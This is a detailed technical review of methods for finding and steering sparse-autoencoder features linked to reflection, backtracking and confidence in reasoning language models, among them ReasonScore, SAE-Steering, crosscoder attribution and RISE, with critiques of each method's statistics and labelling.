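Forty-six features passed, including 61104 for uncertainty, 25953 for exploration, and 4395 and 46691 for reflection. The exploration group also covers connecting ideas and looking at the problem from another angle. Verification does not have a separate group.

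The inspection is weaker evidence than the three criteria suggest. The inspectors saw only reasoning text, from OpenThoughts-114K, so a feature that is just as active on every "however" in a newspaper could have passed. The third criterion is also partly circular, because the score selects features that are active near reasoning words, and a feature that makes such words more likely is then easy to accept as a reasoning feature.

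A pass rate of 23% is hard to interpret without a base rate. Suppose the same people had also inspected 200 features from the middle of the ranking, without knowing where they came from. The score would clearly be useful if they had passed two of them, but much less so if they had passed 30. As other evidence for these features, the paper reports that amplifying some of them lengthens traces and raises some benchmark scores, and that none of the 46 has a close match in an SAE trained on the base model.

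Galichin and colleagues say that the other 154 candidates may also contribute to reasoning, but that their activation patterns were too ambiguous to classify. In *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, a summary for the Moscow institute AIRI, Khamadeev and Galichin (2025) likewise acknowledge that the team has not reliably identified every reasoning feature. The 46 are therefore the features that people found easiest to name. If the model represents reflection through many features that are each hard to interpret, this procedure would discard them.

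Three members of the team later worked on a study with stricter statistics, *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained SAEs on a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and looked for features that are more active on the traces of reasoning models than on ordinary mathematical solutions. They made 108 comparisons between the two kinds of text, using 72 to choose features and 36 to validate them, with permutation tests to screen out chance differences. Of the fifty features that passed, forty responded to whitespace, special characters and other formatting, and ten to mathematical content. The model and the score were different, so the share of formatting features may differ among ReasonScore's candidates. But the result does show that better statistics would not have settled what the 46 features mean. A permutation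 test can establish that a feature is more active on one kind of text, but someone still has to work out why, a step that Dontsov and colleagues describe as subjective.

### Labels from GPT-4o

The team also had GPT-4o label the 46 features. They steered R1-Llama-8B with each feature at strengths from −4 to 4, gave GPT-4o the resulting texts, and asked it which function best described the change. The labels form ten groups. Some match the behaviours the team had found by hand, such as "Self-Correction, Backtracking" and "Exploration of Multiple Methods". Others are much broader, such as "Structural and Logical Organization" and "Semantic Elaboration, Conceptual Depth". Five features fell under "Other Behavior".

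This second check is useful because it does not depend on the passages that the inspectors read, but it does depend on strong steering. In separate tests, the team found that strengths between 1 and 3 worked best for influencing the output without damaging the model's abilities, so some of the texts that GPT-4o saw came from a model steered more strongly than that. GPT-4o also had to describe whatever changed. Having it label randomly chosen features, steered in the same way, would show how often it finds a reasoning function where none is expected.

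Examples from the March 2025 preprint by Galichin and colleagues show that a label can rest on little evidence. The preprint lists feature 62777 under self-correction and backtracking. The example for the amplified feature is "We must ensure that when n=2, the grid still allows a valid path", and the one for the suppressed feature is "We assume the input is valid and proceed with computation." The first sentence checks a special case, which is verification at most, not correction. For feature 15136, labelled as reasoning depth and self-correction, the amplified text includes "But wait—what if we consider another approach?" The model proposes a different algorithm, rejects it in the next sentence and keeps its original method. The text GPT-4o judged was full of the words used to select the feature.

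The features highlighted in the preprint (15136, 17456, 46379 and 62777) do not appear in the published results. A feature's number is its position in one trained dictionary, so numbers from the preprint may not refer to the same features in the published SAE.

### What the default settings favour

The team took the window size from work on extracting key phrases from documents and chose $\alpha = 0.7$ "as a reasonable default". They say that both need further ablation studies. These settings affect what kind of feature the score can find.

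The window favours features that are active briefly. Reflection can last for many sentences, and a feature that represented it might stay active throughout. Imagine a trace of 1,000 tokens with ten reasoning words whose windows do not overlap, so that 60 tokens lie inside windows and 940 outside. The model re-checks its work in three passages of 100 tokens each, which together contain five of the ten windows. A feature that is active at constant strength throughout these passages, and nowhere else, is active on 30 of the 60 window tokens (50%) and 270 of the other 940 (29%). A second feature, equally strong but active only on those 30 window tokens, has figures of 50% and zero. If total activation per token is the same inside and outside the windows, the first feature gets less than half the score of the second, even before the entropy term, although the first tracks re-checking perfectly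 and the second responds to the phrases that go with it.

The entropy term favours features that respond to all ten words, even though the words belong to different behaviours. "Maybe" and "perhaps" express hesitation, while "alternatively" and "another" often introduce a new approach. A feature specific to backtracking should respond only to the second pair, like the two-word feature in the table, and would therefore score 0.0066 instead of 0.018. ReasonScore thus works against the separation into behaviours that the team later made by hand. Its best candidates may be features for something all these words have in common, such as a conversational tone or the comma after an opening "However" or "Wait". Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by making a separate word list for each strategy. They also object that a highly active feature does not necessarily control what the model does. By their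 measure, at most a third of ReasonScore's candidates could steer a reasoning strategy.

The score also compares reasoning words only with the rest of the same traces, which is mostly calculation, algebra and code. A general feature for hedged or informal English would therefore score highly, even if it were just as active in a film review.

### The same score on another model

In a separate release, caiovicentino1 applied the method to Qwen3.5-4B, training an SAE with 40,960 features on layer 18 using educational web pages. caiovicentino1 then computed ReasonScore from 300 samples of OpenThoughts-114K and 300 web pages. This version uses web text for comparison instead of the rest of the traces, so it also gives higher scores to features that respond to the general style of a trace.

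The developer's second change was to leave out the division by $\log 10$. For an evenly spread feature, this raises the entropy from 1 to 2.30 and the factor $H_i^{0.7}$ from 1 to 1.79. If such a feature had a share of 0.010 both inside and outside the windows, it would score 0.0079, where the original formula gives zero. That score would have placed it seventh in the release's ranking, ahead of a feature at 0.0077. Without the normalisation, the subtraction no longer removes features that are active everywhere.

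Feature 11424 came first with a score of 0.0171. It responds most strongly to "however", "therefore", "another" and "but", and its entropy of 2.19 is 95% of the maximum. A wide spread is not unusual in this dictionary, where 7,259 features had an entropy above 1.0 on the developer's test prompts, roughly equivalent to an even spread over three words. The entropy term can rule out narrow features, but thousands remain, and their order depends largely on their shares of the activation.

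The developer also checked whether the top features were related to correct answers. The model solved 44 of 50 grade-school mathematics problems, and the developer ranked features by the difference in their average activation between correct and incorrect solutions. ReasonScore's top five features showed little difference, and the two methods selected almost entirely different features. Amplifying the five together reduced the number of correct answers by four. The developer concluded that the features encode "reasoning rhetoric, not computation". This is weak evidence against the original 46 features, because the developer had only six incorrect solutions to compare and used a modified score. A feature could also track hesitation accurately without being related to correctness, since a model can hesitate on problems that it goes on to solve.

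## Can features be chosen by their effect on the output instead?

ReasonScore ranks features by when they are active, but a feature can be active on every "wait" without influencing what the model writes next. Suppose two features are always active together just before "wait", and later layers read only the second. Any score based on activations ranks them equally, yet steering with the first does nothing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves more generally that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary text do not determine the effect of steering in a direction in which the activations never vary on that text.

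In an example chosen after the fact, Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

Researchers still often choose features by activation and then intervene on them. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), for instance, picked the three features with the highest total activity on an easy task and suppressed them while the model was thinking. The alternative is to select features from the start by their effect on the output.

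### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which directly influence the tokens it generates. They measure both with the logit lens. This multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream vector into one logit per vocabulary token. The 20 tokens with the highest values are the ones the feature promotes most.

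The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, the team gives the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplifies the feature strongly. They then take whichever of the 20 promoted tokens the model ranks highest and compute

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

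where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracket is close to 1, so the score is roughly the gain in probability.

Feature 9508 at layer 8 of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. At moderate strength, it had no clear effect on a story that began "She saw a". At high strength, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". Feature 8827 at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

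The "primary" example suggests that strongly amplifying a feature that detects "wait" might make the model continue as if it had just written "wait". In a reasoning trace, the usual continuation is a re-check, so the steered text would look like reflection even though the feature normally just detects the word.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Features in the layers between mostly scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both. If R1-Llama-8B is similar, the layer Galichin and colleagues used, layer 19 of 32, falls in this middle zone, where a feature may act mainly through later layers. ReasonScore can also pick up both high-input and high-output features, because its window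 includes each reasoning word and the two tokens before it, but it does not distinguish them.

Filtering features by output score improved steering, but by less than the reported two- to threefold gain. Arad and colleagues measured that gain on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, against the published SAE results. Their own unfiltered runs already scored higher than those results. Compared with the unfiltered runs, filtering raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench also pairs each concept with one feature, so removing a feature appears to remove its concept from the average, while rival methods were scored on every concept.

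### SAE-Steering

Fang and colleagues applied the same idea to reasoning. Their method, SAE-Steering, looks for features that control one of five strategies, each with its own list of keywords:

| Strategy | What the model does | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | Rephrases the problem or clarifies its constraints | problem, question, statement, reads, says |
| Procedural planning | Defines a sub-task or outlines a plan | let, need, planning, decomposition |
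| Backtracking | Identifies a mistake and tries to correct it, or returns to an earlier step | earlier, previous, initial, back |
| Multi-perspective verification | Checks a conclusion by another method or on specific cases | another, example, case, approach |
| Hypothesis reasoning | Makes an assumption or asks "what if" | maybe, perhaps, assume, suppose, if |

To build the lists, Fang and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Qwen3-8B to past AIME problems. One author collected 50 passages for each strategy, and the team chose keywords from the 20 most frequent words in each set. The annotation took three to four hours. "Wait" is not on any list, which avoids one of ReasonScore's problems. However, the lists do not separate the behaviours cleanly. A model that writes "let me try another approach" may be backtracking by abandoning its method, but two of those words count towards verification.

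The first stage multiplies every decoder direction by the unembedding matrix $U$:

$$L = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\, U$$

Row $i$ of $L$ shows how much one unit of feature $i$ adds to the logit of each token. The method keeps a feature if at least two of its ten most promoted tokens are keywords for the same strategy and each of these gains more than 0.1. This left 143 of 65,536 features for R1-Llama-8B and 357 for Qwen3-8B. A feature for a single word can pass this test if two forms of the word count as two tokens. The tokens that a feature promotes are often forms of one word, as with "hair", "Hair" and "hairs" in Arad and colleagues' example.

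The second stage tests the survivors by steering. For each of 50 validation responses, the model continues a partial trace for 512 tokens, once normally and once with the feature added at every step. GPT-4o then judges whether the steered continuation shows more of the target strategy. A feature's effectiveness is the share of the 50 cases in which it does:

$$\text{Effectiveness}(i) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{p=1}^{50} J_{p,i}$$

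Here $J_{p,i}$ is 1 if the judge sees an increase on response $p$ and 0 otherwise. Fang and colleagues searched for a steering strength by working down from 15, and averaged the results over the validation responses. They then used the top-ranked feature for each strategy to control it.

The first stage takes little compute and makes this much heavier test practical by reducing the number of features to test. Testing 143 features on 50 responses takes about 3.7 million steered tokens, not counting the search for the right steering strength. Testing the whole dictionary would take about 1.7 billion.

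### Does the test favour SAE-Steering?

Fang and colleagues had their first stage and ReasonScore each select the same number of features. They then compared precision, which is the share of selected features that could control a reasoning strategy.

| | R1-Llama-8B (143 features) | Qwen3-8B (357 features) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-Steering, first stage | 0.61 ± 0.08 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| ReasonScore | 0.33 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |

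On R1-Llama-8B, this is about 87 working features compared with 47. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either model, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But several choices in the test favour a method that selects on output tokens.

The layer matters most. The SAEs are trained on the last layer, and if they use that layer's output, as the description suggests, no further attention or MLP layers follow. Adding a decoder direction there adds a fixed, token-specific offset to each logit at every step, apart from some rescaling in the final normalisation. The first stage computes exactly these offsets, so it comes close to measuring the intervention itself. Steering there can change the model's later reasoning only by changing the tokens it generates, which then become part of its input. ReasonScore was designed for a middle layer, where a feature can still act through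 many later layers.

The judge's instructions are also biased towards visible wording, because they suggest counting how often the strategy occurs in each text and checking whether the number rises. A steered trace could pass by announcing "another approach" three times without trying one. The judges agreed with human annotators in 82% of cases, but the annotators were also asked whether the text showed the strategy more explicitly, so both could be responding to the same phrases.

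Fang and colleagues respond to the suspicion that the features only promote words by pointing out that the features controlled strategies far better than directly boosting the keywords' logits did. In one example, boosting "another" led the model to write "let me check m=another value" and carry on as before, whereas the feature led it to propose a different approach. This shows that the effect extends beyond the listed keywords, but it may still consist only of promoting words, since a last-layer feature changes the logits of the entire vocabulary, including the words in phrases such as "Alternatively, maybe I can think of".

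The precision figures are hard to interpret for two further reasons. First, ReasonScore's candidates had not gone through Galichin and colleagues' manual inspection, which also considers a feature's effect on the logits. Second, Fang and colleagues give no cut-off for when a feature counts as controlling a strategy, and no result for randomly chosen features. Any disturbance changes how a trace continues, and the new continuation will sometimes contain more verification by luck. Without a random baseline, it is unclear how much of ReasonScore's 0.33 is better than chance.

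The test is still roughly right for someone who wants to steer a model, and SAE-Steering's advantage is large. But it is a poor test of which features represent reflection, because a feature that reliably activates on doubt but does not directly change the next word would count as a failure. Promoting the right words also does not guarantee success, since 39% of the features from SAE-Steering's first stage failed on R1-Llama-8B and 48% failed on Qwen3-8B.

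### Results by layer, and what a list of promoted words can miss

The first stage found few candidates in the early layers of Qwen3-8B. Fang and colleagues also measured how well the three best features per strategy worked at each layer. Control was poor in the early layers, and strong and fairly stable beyond layer 20. Their chart's scale runs from 0.5 to 0.9, which suggests that the best features passed in about half of the cases even at the poor layers. This is another reason to want a random baseline.

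The team concludes that reasoning control should target the middle to late layers. The evidence for the late layers is good, but the early layers were not tested fairly, because the steering test included no features that work without directly promoting a keyword.

Using a fixed list of promoted tokens also assumes that a feature has much the same effect in every context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by removing the same active feature in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the logits. Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. The effects of features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, were more often structured but usually spread over several directions. The effects of features tied to operations on the prompt, such as copying a word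 from earlier in the text, were mostly diffuse.

Backtracking seems closer to copying than to recalling a fact, because what a model writes when it returns to an earlier step depends on that step. A feature that supports backtracking might promote "earlier" in one trace and a particular equation in another. SAE-Steering would favour features that introduce backtracking with stock phrases over features that help carry it out.

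Ranking features one at a time can also miss useful ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, took the 100 features that ranked highest by activation statistics for tasks such as changing sentiment. They kept the top 50 and replaced the rest with random picks from slightly further down the ranking. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original, although a few of 32 random sets might do so by luck. More convincingly, including features whose decoder directions resembled those of the top-ranked ones improved the average success rate in all 24 comparisons, by up to 4.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, which can leave closely related features with very different scores. If backtracking is split in the same way, SAE-Steering's single best feature for it captures only part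 of the behaviour.

### Crosscoder attribution

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, used a method that takes the later layers into account. They trained a crosscoder on R1-Llama-8B and its base model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features from two models. Theirs has 32,768 features and reads the residual stream after layer 15. Each feature has one activation and two decoder directions, one for each model.

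The team wanted to know which features make R1-Llama-8B more or less likely to write "wait". They collected 620 traces and cut each one off just before the first "wait". For a trace $x$, let $M(x)$ be the total probability that the model gives to all spellings of "wait" as the next token. The contribution of feature $j$ is the drop in this probability when its activation $f_j$ at the last token is set to zero:

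$$m_j(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j \leftarrow 0)$$

Measuring this directly takes one run of the model for every feature and one without any change, or about 20 million runs for 620 traces. A linear approximation avoids this. Let $a$ be the residual stream vector at the last token and $v_j$ the feature's decoder direction for the reasoning model. Removing the feature changes $a$ to $a - f_j v_j$. If the change is small, the effect on $M$ is approximately the size of the step multiplied by the slope in that direction:

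$$M(a - f_j v_j) \approx M(a) - f_j\, v_j^{\top} \nabla_a M$$

Subtracting both sides from $M(a)$ gives the estimate

$$m_j(x) \approx f_j\, v_j^{\top} \nabla_a M$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the same for every feature, so one forward and one backward pass give estimates for all 32,768 features on a trace. Each feature's score is the average of its estimates over the 620 traces. Unlike the logit lens, the gradient passes through all the layers above layer 15. The formula also includes the activation $f_j$, so a feature that could promote "wait" scores zero wherever it is inactive.

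The toy dictionary from the first section shows how this works. There, the vector $(5, 2, 4)$ was the sum of feature 1 at strength 6 and feature 3 at strength 3. Suppose the probability of "wait" is 0.5 and the gradient is $(0.01, 0.04, -0.01)$. Its dot product with $d_1$ is 0.03 and with $d_3$ is −0.03, so

$$m_1 \approx 6 \times 0.03 = 0.18, \qquad m_3 \approx 3 \times (-0.03) = -0.09$$

Feature 1 promotes "wait", so removing it should lower the probability of "wait" to about 0.32. Feature 3 suppresses "wait", so removing it should raise the probability to about 0.59. If the probability follows a logistic curve, the exact values are 0.33 and 0.59.

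The estimate is much worse when the token's probability is close to 1. Suppose the probability of "wait" is 0.98 and one feature contributes 6 to the underlying logit. Probability barely changes with the logit at that point, so the estimated effect is only 0.12, but removing the feature would lower the probability by 0.87. The method can therefore underrate the most influential features in such cases.

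Guo and colleagues checked gradient estimates of this kind against real interventions on four ordinary language models. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the estimate had the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for a prediction based on the relation between activations and outputs. The estimates also worked well for steering at a feature's maximum activation, but failed for most features at five times that level. The tasks were short, such as naming capitals and adding numbers, so the results give good general support for the method but no direct evidence about reasoning traces.

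### Promoters and suppressors of "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues kept the 50 features with the highest average scores and the 50 with the lowest, then read the passages on which each feature was most active. The 50 promoters were mostly active on "wait" and "But", in passages where the model was backtracking or checking its work. When the team decoded the features through an unrelated pattern-completion prompt, the promoters again yielded "Wait" and similar tokens. Amplifying many of them made the model repeat "wait". Most of the promoters therefore seem to be tied to the word itself and may have no further role in reflection.

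The suppressors were more varied. Some were active where the model returned to an earlier step or expressed uncertainty, and others where it was finishing. Feature 1565 responds to full stops at the end of the reasoning, and feature 32252 to the final answer in mathematical problems. Decoding the suppressors showed no clear pattern.

Features for returning to an earlier step make "wait" less likely, and part of the reason could be arithmetic. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a feature that promotes any alternative to "wait" also suppresses "wait". Suppose the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.5 and "Alternatively" 0.2. A feature that adds 1 to the logit of "Alternatively" lowers the probability of "wait" to 0.37, so it would count as a suppressor even though it introduces a new approach. Suppressing "wait" is therefore not the same as suppressing reflection,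 and a search that kept only the promoters would have missed some of the most relevant candidates.

The lists also depend on which traces the team sampled. Every trace was about to continue with "wait", so features that are active only when the model continues without reconsidering could not make the lists. Averaging across traces hides other features, since one that promotes "wait" in half of the traces and suppresses it equally in the other half scores near zero.

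### The selection methods side by side

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Labels | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonScore (Galichin and colleagues) | Activation near reasoning words compared with the rest of the trace | One pass over 10 million tokens, then manual inspection of 200 features | Ten words | Selects features that detect the words without affecting the output; penalises features for a single behaviour |
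| Output score (Arad and colleagues) | Whether strong steering makes the model write the tokens that the feature promotes | One forward pass per feature | None for the score; someone must match features to concepts | Favours features for particular words; the neutral prompt gives the model nothing to re-check |
| SAE-Steering, first stage (Fang and colleagues) | Number of strategy keywords among the ten most promoted tokens | One matrix multiplication | Five keyword lists, drawn from 250 passages | Misses features that act through later layers or promote different words in different contexts |
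| SAE-Steering, second stage (Fang and colleagues) | How often a judge sees more of the strategy after steering | 50 steered continuations of 512 tokens per feature, plus the search for a strength | Strategy descriptions and a language model as judge | Can mistake phrases for behaviour; ignores whether the feature is active when the model reflects unprompted |
| Crosscoder attribution (Troitskii and colleagues) | Estimated effect of removing a feature on the probability of "wait" | One forward and one backward pass for each of 620 traces | The spellings of "wait" | Underrates features when "wait" is almost certain; counts features for other reflective phrases as suppressors |

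## What does a dictionary trained on whole reasoning steps find?

Token-level SAEs read one activation at a time, and a single token is often a poor unit for studying reflection. The word "Wait" can introduce a check of earlier work, as in "Wait, is that right?", or a further requirement of the question, as in "Wait, the question also asks for the perimeter". The activation at "Wait" includes information about the preceding text, but the words that distinguish the two cases have not been written yet. Some reflective behaviour also has no characteristic word. A model that writes "3² − 5·3 + 6 = 0" to check a root is verifying, although the line looks like any other algebra. A research summary from MATS, a fellowship programme in AI safety, similarly reports that token-level attributes could not trivially explain a direction linked to backtracking.

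### Turning a step into one vector

Several groups have therefore trained dictionaries on one vector per step. RISE, the method in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, splits a response at its line breaks and takes the residual stream vector at the delimiter that ends each step, when the model has processed the whole step. The team, from Google DeepMind and the University of Texas at Austin, collected responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to 500 training problems from the MATH dataset. Their SAE has 2,048 features for a vector of 1,536 numbers. They chose a small dictionary because they expect reasoning behaviours to be much simpler than language as a whole.

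Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, averaged the activations of all tokens in each sentence. They took 430,122 sentences from the traces of nine reasoning models on 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam benchmark. Their dictionaries have only 5 to 50 features, with three active per sentence. The dictionary size is meant to match the number of distinct reasoning operations in a model.

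Averaging over a sentence favours features that stay active throughout it, the kind that ReasonScore's short window penalises. In a sentence of 20 tokens, a feature that is active at strength 10 only on "wait" contributes 0.5 to the average, while one that is active at strength 2 on every token contributes 2.

At the delimiter, the model is about to choose the first word of the next step. RISE's main experiments use the last layer, which is closest to that choice, so an active feature may be related more to an upcoming "Wait" than to the step that has just ended.

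### What the dictionaries contain

To name their features, Venhoff and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini read 100 of the sentences that most strongly activated each feature and 100 random ones from the same cluster. A second model then scored each set of categories on whether that model could sort sentences using the descriptions, how well sentences fitted their categories, and how distinct the categories were. The combined score levelled off at 10 to 20 features, and the team selected dictionaries of 5 to 15.

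An earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, lists 15 categories for layer 6 of R1-Llama-8B. Most describe ordinary problem-solving, such as recalling formulas or restating data. Three are close to the behaviours this report covers: "Expressing Uncertainty", "Confirming Reasoning Steps" and "Verifying Intermediate Steps". The example for the third is "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?" There is no category for backtracking.

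The categories also depend on the size of the dictionary. A 25-feature dictionary for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model includes "Self-correction cues" and "Speculating Alternatives", while a five-feature dictionary for the 14-billion-parameter model has a single category, "Metacognitive Markers". The example for "Self-correction cues" is "Wait, but wait a second", so a sentence-level feature can still do little more than detect particular words.

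The RISE team looked for features of reflection and backtracking by having GPT-5 label each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and recording which features were most active on each kind. They then plotted the features' decoder directions on a two-dimensional map that places similar directions close together. The directions for reflection and backtracking formed fairly compact groups, while those for other steps were scattered.

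To compare layers, they used the silhouette score. For a direction whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Separation was generally better in later layers, with a slight dip just before the last. Reflection and backtracking were much harder to separate from each other than from other steps. The team normalised the scores across layers, so the chart shows which layers separate the groups best, but not how well they separate them. For example, raw scores between 0.02 and 0.05 could produce the same curve as raw scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

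The same procedure also separated responses under 1,000 tokens from those over 8,000, most clearly in the middle to late layers. Response length is a possible confound, because long responses probably contain more reflection. A feature that is active far into long responses would therefore also be more active on reflection steps.

### Where the labels come in

RISE describes its method as unsupervised, which is true only of the training, as with other SAEs. Finding the reflection features depends on GPT-5's labels. RISE discards features that are strongly active for more than one behaviour and averages the decoder directions of the remaining reflection features into a single reflection vector. This vector still comes from comparing labelled groups, as a contrastive-mean direction does, but the dictionary limits the choice to directions it has learned and makes it easier to drop directions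 that mix behaviours.

The labels are also closely tied to wording. GPT-5 saw each step on its own, so it had to infer from the phrasing whether the step re-examined earlier ones. Its instructions defined reflection as checking earlier reasoning and stating uncertainty, which combines reflection with hesitation. The team also labelled the steps by keyword, using phrases such as "wait", "make sure" and "think again" for reflection, and "alternatively" and "another approach" for backtracking. The keyword labels agreed with each language model's labels on more than 85% of steps.

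The team presents this as evidence that the labels are reliable, but it also suggests that GPT-5 added little beyond what a word list provides. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. If 75% of steps were "other", 20% reflection and 5% backtracking, two methods that assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 60% of the time.

Venhoff and colleagues used labels only after training, to describe the features, but the wording of their prompt matters here too. They told o4-mini that the sentences were grouped by their role in the reasoning process and asked for their cognitive function. As a check, a person who had not seen o4-mini's titles wrote titles for 15 categories from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Eight matched o4-mini's titles, six matched partly and one did not match.

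Where the titles differed, the person tended to name the subject matter. For example, the person titled one category "Calculate physical properties", while o4-mini titled it "Applying Known Formulas". The researchers conclude that o4-mini had captured the higher-level function. But the feature could just as well respond to physics, with the prompt leading o4-mini to describe it as a kind of reasoning. Giving o4-mini the same prompt with sentences sorted purely by topic would show how readily it describes topics as kinds of reasoning.

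### Does training recover the true directions?

The RISE team also gives a theoretical reason to trust the dictionary. Their theorem assumes that every delimiter activation has the form

$$h = Wa + \varepsilon$$

where the columns of $W$ are the true behaviour directions, at most $k$ entries of $a$ are non-zero, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is bounded. It also assumes that:

- the cosine similarity between any two directions is at most $\mu$, which is below 1;
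- $k$ is smaller than $c/\mu$ for some constant $c$;
- every non-zero entry of $a$ has a size of at least $\alpha$;
- the SAE uses ReLU.

With unlimited data, the theorem states, any local optimum of the training objective recovers the columns of $W$, apart from their order and lengths.

The proof needs stronger assumptions than these. To show that the encoder can distinguish active directions from inactive ones, it bounds the interference from other active directions by $(k-1)\mu\alpha$. That bound holds only if no active entry is larger than $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ is also the minimum, all active behaviours would have to be equally strong.

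Suppose instead that two behaviours have perpendicular directions, and that one is active at strength 10 and the other at strength 1. An inactive direction with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the stronger behaviour's direction would have a dot product of about 2 with the activation, while the weaker behaviour's direction would have a dot product of 1. The proof also needs steps in which one behaviour is active almost alone. It shows that wrong dictionaries have a higher loss than the right one, but training could still get stuck at a wrong one.

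The team checked the assumptions about the similarity between directions and the number active at once, but not the one about minimum strength. Since nobody knows the true $W$, they ran both checks on the learned dictionary and argued that its low reconstruction error makes it a reasonable stand-in. However, sparse training pushes a dictionary towards few active features whatever the structure of the data, so passing this check is weak evidence that the activations have the assumed form.

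Venhoff and colleagues used much smaller dictionaries and found cosine similarities between decoder directions consistently near 1, the opposite of what the theorem assumes. To test stability, they retrained a 15-feature SAE five times from different random starts and paired up the features between runs. On average, 93.3% of pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. But if the directions in this SAE are also nearly parallel, many wrongly paired features would pass the same threshold. The similarity of mismatched pairs would provide the missing baseline.

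### Rescaling the component that is already there

Instead of adding a fixed vector, RISE rescales the part of the activation that already lies along the chosen direction. For a direction $w$ of length 1,

$$h' = h + \beta\, w\,(w^{\top} h)$$

so the component along $w$ becomes $1 + \beta$ times what it was. The sign of $\beta$ here follows the effect, with positive values producing more reflection, because the signs in the paper's formula and its list of results contradict each other.

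In the toy dictionary, the activation $(5, 2, 4)$ has a component of 6 along $d_1$. Setting $\beta = -1$ removes this component and leaves $(1, -2, 2)$, while $\beta = 1$ doubles it and gives $(9, 6, 6)$. Rescaling along $d_2$ does nothing because the component there is zero. If a component is negative, a positive $\beta$ pushes the activation further in the direction opposite to the feature's. Overlapping features and the average activation also contribute to the component, so it is not the same as the feature's activation in the SAE. If the component is roughly constant from step to step, rescaling it is nearly the same as adding a fixed vector.

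The team applied the reflection vector at the end of every step while the 1.5-billion-parameter model worked on the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The counts appear to be averages per problem.

| Component along the reflection vector | Reflection steps | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, at half its size | 58.6 | −35% |
| Removed | 73.6 | −19% |
| Unchanged | 90.5 | – |
| Doubled | 131.0 | +45% |
| Multiplied by 2.5 | 166.9 | +84% |

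The steady trend is good evidence that the vector influences how often the model writes what GPT-5 would label as reflection. Removing the component still leaves 81% of the reflection steps, so the vector is far from the only cause. Amplification also lengthens the response, so the counts don't show whether reflection takes up a larger share of the trace. The paper does not test a random direction, which would be a useful comparison.

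The team intervened only in the last layer and only at delimiters, so the whole effect must come through the first word or so of each step. In the paper's example, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It writes two reflection steps with suppression, four normally and six with amplification, and reaches the same correct answer each time.

The vectors also worked on other kinds of questions. Without retraining the SAE, the team tried them on GPQA Diamond and on KnowLogic, a test of logical reasoning with everyday knowledge.

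| | GPQA, reflection | GPQA, backtracking | KnowLogic, reflection | KnowLogic, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 45.4 | 6.5 | 26.0 | 2.3 |
| Unchanged | 53.2 | 11.8 | 35.6 | 5.4 |
| Amplified | 62.8 | 20.3 | 51.0 | 9.4 |

This transfer is consistent with general features for reflection and backtracking, but features for the words "Wait" and "Alternatively" should transfer too, because those words can open a step in any subject. The table also doesn't show whether the reflection vector changes backtracking or the backtracking vector changes reflection, which matters because the two groups of directions were hard to separate.

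### Searching for confidence

RISE's second search replaces behaviour labels with entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The team gave every feature an adjustable score, added the decoder directions to the activation in proportion to those scores, and used gradient descent to find the scores that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k\Big]$$

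where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ after the addition. They took the features with the highest scores and called the resulting direction a confidence vector. In the last layer, this search finds features that make the model more certain about the first word of the next step. That is a narrow kind of confidence. A model can be certain that its next word is "Wait" while doubting its answer.

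Steering with this vector on AIME 2025 reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. The most common opening words changed from words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" to numbers and other calculation tokens. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

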